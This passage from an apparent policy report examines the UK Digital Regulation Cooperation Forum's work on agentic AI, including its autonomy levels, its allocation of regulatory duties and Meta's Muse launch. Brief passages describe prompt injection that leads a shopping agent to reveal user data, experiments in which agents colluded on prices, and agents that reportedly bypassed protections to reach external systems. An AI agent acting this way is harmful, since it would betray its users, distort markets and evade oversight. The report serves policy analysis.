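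These methods work well for finding out why a process was slow, because the people who ran or used it can describe what happened. They provide much weaker evidence that the Hub changed what firms did. The evaluators had no comparison group of similar firms that received no advice, and the forum's summary gives no figure for the savings. Firms that have just received free help may also rate it generously, and the evaluation came too early to show whether their products complied with the law or succeeded.

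Eleven of the 20 businesses received only partial assistance from the Hub, and its response times were slow. Jones therefore overstated the results in writing that the Hub had helped 20 businesses launch their products "quickly, responsibly, and confidently".

The full evaluation does not appear to be public as of December 2026. The forum published its own 13-page summary, which combines the CSES findings with comments from the regulators and results from the marketing campaign. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many firms the evaluators interviewed, or whether they spoke to any of the ten applicants that received no advice.

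CSES recommended that the Hub continue, with a modest increase in activity and ambition. It favoured combining an improved advice service with additions such as "regulatory sprints", a term that usually means short, intensive work on one problem. The proposed improvements included help with framing questions, plainer language, separate treatment for simple and complex queries, and a more flexible eight-week limit. The flexibility would make the target more realistic, but some firms had already complained that the advice took too long.

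### The digital library and the Thematic Innovation Hub

The forum's two later projects are meant to reach more firms than the pilot could. In July 2025 the government announced plans for a digital library that would put the four regulators' rules and guidance in one place. Two months later, the forum received £800,000 for a prototype, from the AI Capability Fund run by the government's Regulatory Innovation Office (DRCF, 2025). The grant is almost exactly what the Hub spent on staff in a year, but a library can serve more readers at little extra cost.

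Innovators had told EY Seren that they wanted one place to find all the relevant guidance, but the consultancy also warned that another digital tool could complicate an already crowded field. A library should help firms that know what they are looking for, but it is less clear how it would help those Hub applicants who did not know what to ask. One such applicant told the forum that the regulators had raised issues it had never thought to ask about.

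The DRCF later invited innovators to test the library. The undated invitation, *Help shape the future of digital regulation*, still called it a prototype. The DRCF appears not to have opened a finished version to the public by December 2026.

The Thematic Innovation Hub, which the DRCF launched on 10 October 2025, is the pilot's more direct successor. It works on one subject at a time, whereas the pilot took queries about any digital product. The first theme was agentic AI, meaning systems that can make decisions and act without a direct human prompt. The DRCF asked businesses, academics and civil society where the rules were unclear. An unrelated product, such as the health forum, would fall outside that theme.

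The forum planned to keep advising individual firms, saying that its hybrid model would "continue to offer informal advice", with greater emphasis on webinars and regulatory sprints. But in the launch announcement, it promised only "tailored engagement and regulatory advice" and gave no entry criteria, application process or response time for a single firm's query. The forum's case study page lists only the eight cases from the pilot, so there is little public evidence that the new service has answered individual firms in the same way. The forum has said more themes will follow, but agentic AI appears to be the only one it has chosen as of December 2026.

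## Personal AI agents: from a foresight paper to the launch of Meta's Muse

The forum began work on AI agents in October 2025. Just over 13 months later, Facebook's owner, Meta, launched Muse, a personal agent, in the UK. The case is mainly a test of the forum's timing, because the four regulators were still working out their position as the launch approached.

### What firms asked for

The Thematic Innovation Hub opened with a call for views on agentic AI, which ran from 10 October to 6 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum opened consultation as part of inquiry*, the forum wanted to hear about practical difficulties and legal uncertainties, particularly over liability, data protection and copyright.

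The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper published on 31 March 2026, describes the responses. Respondents wanted to know how existing rules apply when an agent acts for a consumer, and who is legally responsible when several companies are involved. They asked the regulators to consider the duties of companies that build the underlying models, including their duties on fraud. Some supported "Know Your Agent" checks, which would let a business verify an agent's identity and what its user had authorised.

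Some of these requests conflicted. Several respondents wanted regulators to make firms check the components in their AI supply chains, which would add obligations. Industry respondents said it was difficult to monitor every step when several agents interact, and preferred oversight of outputs and outcomes. Several saw a tension between laws that require human control and products designed to reduce it. The paper mostly attributes these views to "some" or "several" respondents, so it is hard to judge how widely they were held.

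The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the forum planned to release more detail on the responses in January 2026. On 10 April, the DRCF (2026) published its takeaways from the series. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported that firms had asked for coordination between regulators and outcome-based rules tied to an agent's level of autonomy.

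### The foresight paper and its five levels of autonomy

The DRCF defined agentic AI as "systems of AI agents that behave and interact autonomously to achieve their objectives". An agent takes in data, makes decisions and acts on them, often by operating other software. A chatbot that looks something up before answering is not an agent under this definition, because it does not then carry out a task. The regulators said they had not tried to agree a common definition across their regimes.

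They did set out five levels of autonomy. Their examples came mostly from offices, such as submitting an expense claim, but the levels apply equally to a household purchase:

| Level | What the system can do | If a washing machine breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to one request, without memory or outside action | Summarises reviews that the user supplies |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools and proposes what to do next | Finds three suitable models and leaves the user to buy one |
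| Operator | Completes a defined task once authorised, and reports back | Orders the chosen model and books delivery |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work itself, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Notices the repair bills, finds a replacement and asks before paying |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions and manages resources with little human help | Replaces the machine from a budget it manages |

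The paper carries the forum's usual disclaimer, so the levels have no legal force and are not the autonomy-based rules that firms had requested.

In March the regulators placed most agents in use at the assistant or operator level, and described the top two levels as largely theoretical. That assessment soon became outdated. The paper cited GAIA, a test of everyday tasks that require tools, on which people originally scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. By the time the paper was published, several leading systems had reached the mid-to-high 80s. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached external systems.

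The regulators identified some risks specific to delegation. One is "action bundling", in which an agent compares products, accepts terms, pays and shares personal data so quickly that the user never experiences these as separate decisions. Frequent approval requests would slow the agent down, but users might tire of them and start agreeing automatically. Another risk is "choice outsourcing". If people stop comparing products themselves, shops may compete to be chosen by the agent instead of offering the best product or price, and the agent's supplier may have commercial reasons to prefer some shops.

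Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the AI reads. A web page could contain a hidden instruction for a shopping agent to reveal its user's private information. The risk is greater than with an ordinary chatbot because an agent reads material from many sources and can act on what it finds.

The regulators were more tentative about collusion. In several experiments, AI agents settled on prices above the competitive level and kept them there without being told to collude. In others, agents divided markets among themselves. These were all simulations or controlled experiments, so they show that collusion is possible but not how common it would be among real shops.

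### One purchase under four regulators

The four regulators agreed in the paper that existing law covers agents, and used a large retailer's customer assistant as an example. A personal agent is a harder case because its supplier is usually not the retailer.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to replace a broken washing machine for under £400 and spread the cost. The agent reads old emails to find the machine's size, compares several shops, accepts one shop's terms, applies for credit and gives a courier the customer's address.

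Data protection law, which the ICO enforces, applies when the agent reads the emails. The organisation responsible for the data may use only what the task requires, so searching for one receipt would not justify copying the whole inbox. The organisation must also explain how it uses the customer's information. If software alone decides whether to grant credit, the law may require meaningful human involvement.

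An agent that compares shops could fall under Ofcom's regulation, because a service that searches more than one website or database may count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content, such as fraud, or content harmful to children. The regulators stressed that this depends on the facts of each case.

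A company whose agent arranges borrowing or gives regulated financial advice may need FCA authorisation. An authorised firm must meet the Consumer Duty, which requires it to deliver good outcomes for customers and avoid foreseeable harm.

The CMA can enforce consumer law against both the agent's supplier and the shop. The supplier must not mislead customers about what the agent can do, and both companies' contract terms must be fair. Competition law could also apply if, for example, shops used pricing agents that colluded.

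Each of these duties is fairly clear on its own. It is harder to say who should put things right if the agent buys the wrong machine. The agent's supplier may have built it on another company's model, the shop's page may have contained an error, or a criminal may have planted an instruction there. The DRCF called this the "many hands problem". The customer may not know where to complain, and if agents combine data without human oversight, it may be unclear which organisation is responsible for that data under the UK GDPR.

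Some respondents to the call for views cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which an airline was held liable for bad advice from its chatbot. That dispute was simpler because the airline both ran the chatbot and sold the ticket. With a personal agent, at least two companies could blame each other.

The regulators hold that organisations remain responsible for obeying the law when their agents act autonomously. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by arguing that its agent acted alone, but this does not determine which company is responsible. The regulators suggested mapping the systems involved and keeping logs, and thought specialised "transparency agents" might one day record transactions between other agents. Such records would help establish what happened, but someone would still have to decide who bears the loss.

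The paper also leaves open a trade-off between letting people move their data and limiting how much of it agents use. Respondents wanted people to be able to transfer their data between agents, so that companies already holding the data did not dominate the market. Data protection law requires an agent to use no more personal data than it needs, although the two aims are compatible in principle, since the UK GDPR also gives people a right to data portability. But the paper discusses them in separate chapters and gives no worked example of how much of a customer's history a new agent may import.

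### The joint statement and the letter to ministers

Between March and October, two of the regulators suggested that existing law might not be enough. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules as banking agents spread. Neely reports that on 8 October the ICO acknowledged that current methods of training AI models are technically difficult to reconcile with data protection law, and said it was raising the limits of the law with government. Both positions are consistent with the foresight paper, because a law can apply to a product without regulating it well.

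On 30 October the four regulators issued a DRCF joint statement on personal AI agents. It carried more weight than the foresight paper because they presented it as their own position rather than as material for debate. They listed the law that already applies, including competition, consumer protection, data protection, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security requirements. They also described their current work and how they would continue to cooperate.

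By then Muse was close to its UK launch. Ingham (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, that Muse had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada.

A week later the regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the Minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) published the letter the same day, 16 November, and described it as an update for ministers and a statement of what the regulators expected from firms. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which draws on two published summaries, lists these expectations:

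- Before launch, firms must meet their legal duties and check whether they need authorisation or registration.
- They must assess the risks and put safeguards in place. The regulators named fraud and scams, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations, decisions or information.
- Users must remain in control and understand the risks specific to agents.
- Agents must not undermine the resilience of the systems they connect to.
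- Firms must assess later changes to the product in the same way, and keep talking to regulators after launch.

The regulators also addressed companies, particularly in finance and telecoms, that make deals with agent suppliers. Those companies keep their existing duties to customers who act through an agent.

None of this was new law. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's most pointed complaint, that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Some firms had come forward early, but a firm could evidently speak to one regulator and neglect another. The forum cannot make a company notify all four regulators before a launch, so a public complaint to ministers was probably the strongest pressure they could apply together.

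Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, welcomed the letter and criticised the government because, to Loosemore's knowledge, no senior figure had published an equivalent position on how government would respond. People will use agents to deal with public services as well as shops. Loosemore argued that mistakes in public services can have profound consequences and need different forms of redress, so the rules should not simply follow those for online shopping.

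The criticism is right about a gap in what the forum can do. Part of the problem falls within the ICO's remit, because it regulates how public bodies use personal data. But the government, rather than any of the four regulators, decides whether, for example, the tax authority should accept a return that an agent has completed.

### The launch of Muse

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) called it the first AI agent product from a Big Tech company to reach the country. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted continuing security concerns about what user data Muse might access.

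The CMA reported the clearest result. In a launch-day statement, the CMA (2026) said it had been talking to Meta for several weeks, since Meta told it of the planned launch. Meta then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not specify the changes, as Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) pointed out. The article's headline overstates the CMA's role, because the CMA described changes made after discussions and did not mention an order.

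Without seeing the old and new wording, outsiders cannot tell whether the changes were substantial. The statement indicates that the CMA wanted the terms to match the marketing and to contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. It also wanted users to understand what could happen if they give an agent more access or more freedom to act. The CMA said its discussions with Meta were continuing and that it would review how Muse worked in practice.

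The ICO concentrated on supervision after launch. Its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said in the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The scheme is meant to let the ICO examine the technology and users' experience and feedback as Muse develops. Arnold did not say how often Meta would report, how long the scheme would last or whether the ICO would publish anything from it. Meta could presumably withdraw without breaking the law, although the ICO would keep its ordinary powers to investigate.

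Monitoring matters more here because the ICO's detailed guidance on agentic AI was not ready. The ICO had planned it for 2026/27, and its six-week call for evidence opened only on 8 October, so it would have closed around 19 November, five days before the launch. The ICO had published some initial expectations for consumer agents by then. The CMA was better prepared, having issued guidance on AI agents and consumer law by March.

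The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on launch day, covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reported the FCA's central warning that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it from financial regulation. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA was most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may come within the rules as they gain features. The FCA does not appear to have said publicly whether Muse needs authorisation.

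Ofcom appears to have made no statement of its own on the launch. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) lists statements only from the other three regulators. Ofcom had signed the joint statement and the letter, and the CMA said it had worked with Ofcom in anticipation of such products. However, the launch-day statements did not address whether the Online Safety Act covers Muse.

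Faisal described the three statements as coordinated, and the regulators did coordinate in some practical ways. The CMA set up a form for people to report their experiences with Muse or other agents, and presented it as a joint effort with the other members. The form covers consumer protection, privacy, payments and financial services, but the CMA's description of it does not mention online safety. The CMA and the ICO also published joint advice to check what an agent can access and to consider starting with its most limited mode.

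| Action | Taken by | Effect on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 30 October | All four | Restated existing duties |
| Letter to ministers, 16 November | All four | Set out expectations before launch |
| Talks about Muse's terms | CMA | Meta changed the terms |
| Monitoring and reporting scheme | ICO | Meta agreed to report voluntarily |
| Expectations for agents in finance | FCA | Meta must check whether it needs authorisation |
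| Tips for consumers | CMA and ICO | None directly |
| Form for reporting experiences | CMA, with the other members | May provide evidence for later action |

The two commitments specific to Muse came from Meta's dealings with individual regulators. Both were voluntary, but Meta made them to bodies that can investigate and fine it. The forum may have helped the CMA and the ICO prepare and avoid contradicting each other, though their statements do not show what either would have done without it.

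The regulators did at least influence the product before it reached British consumers. The CMA secured its changes within weeks, much faster than the AI and Digital Hub had answered queries, although the CMA was applying only one body of law.

On 30 November, the FCA followed up with examples of good and poor practice. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. As of early December, none of the four regulators appears to have announced enforcement action over Muse.
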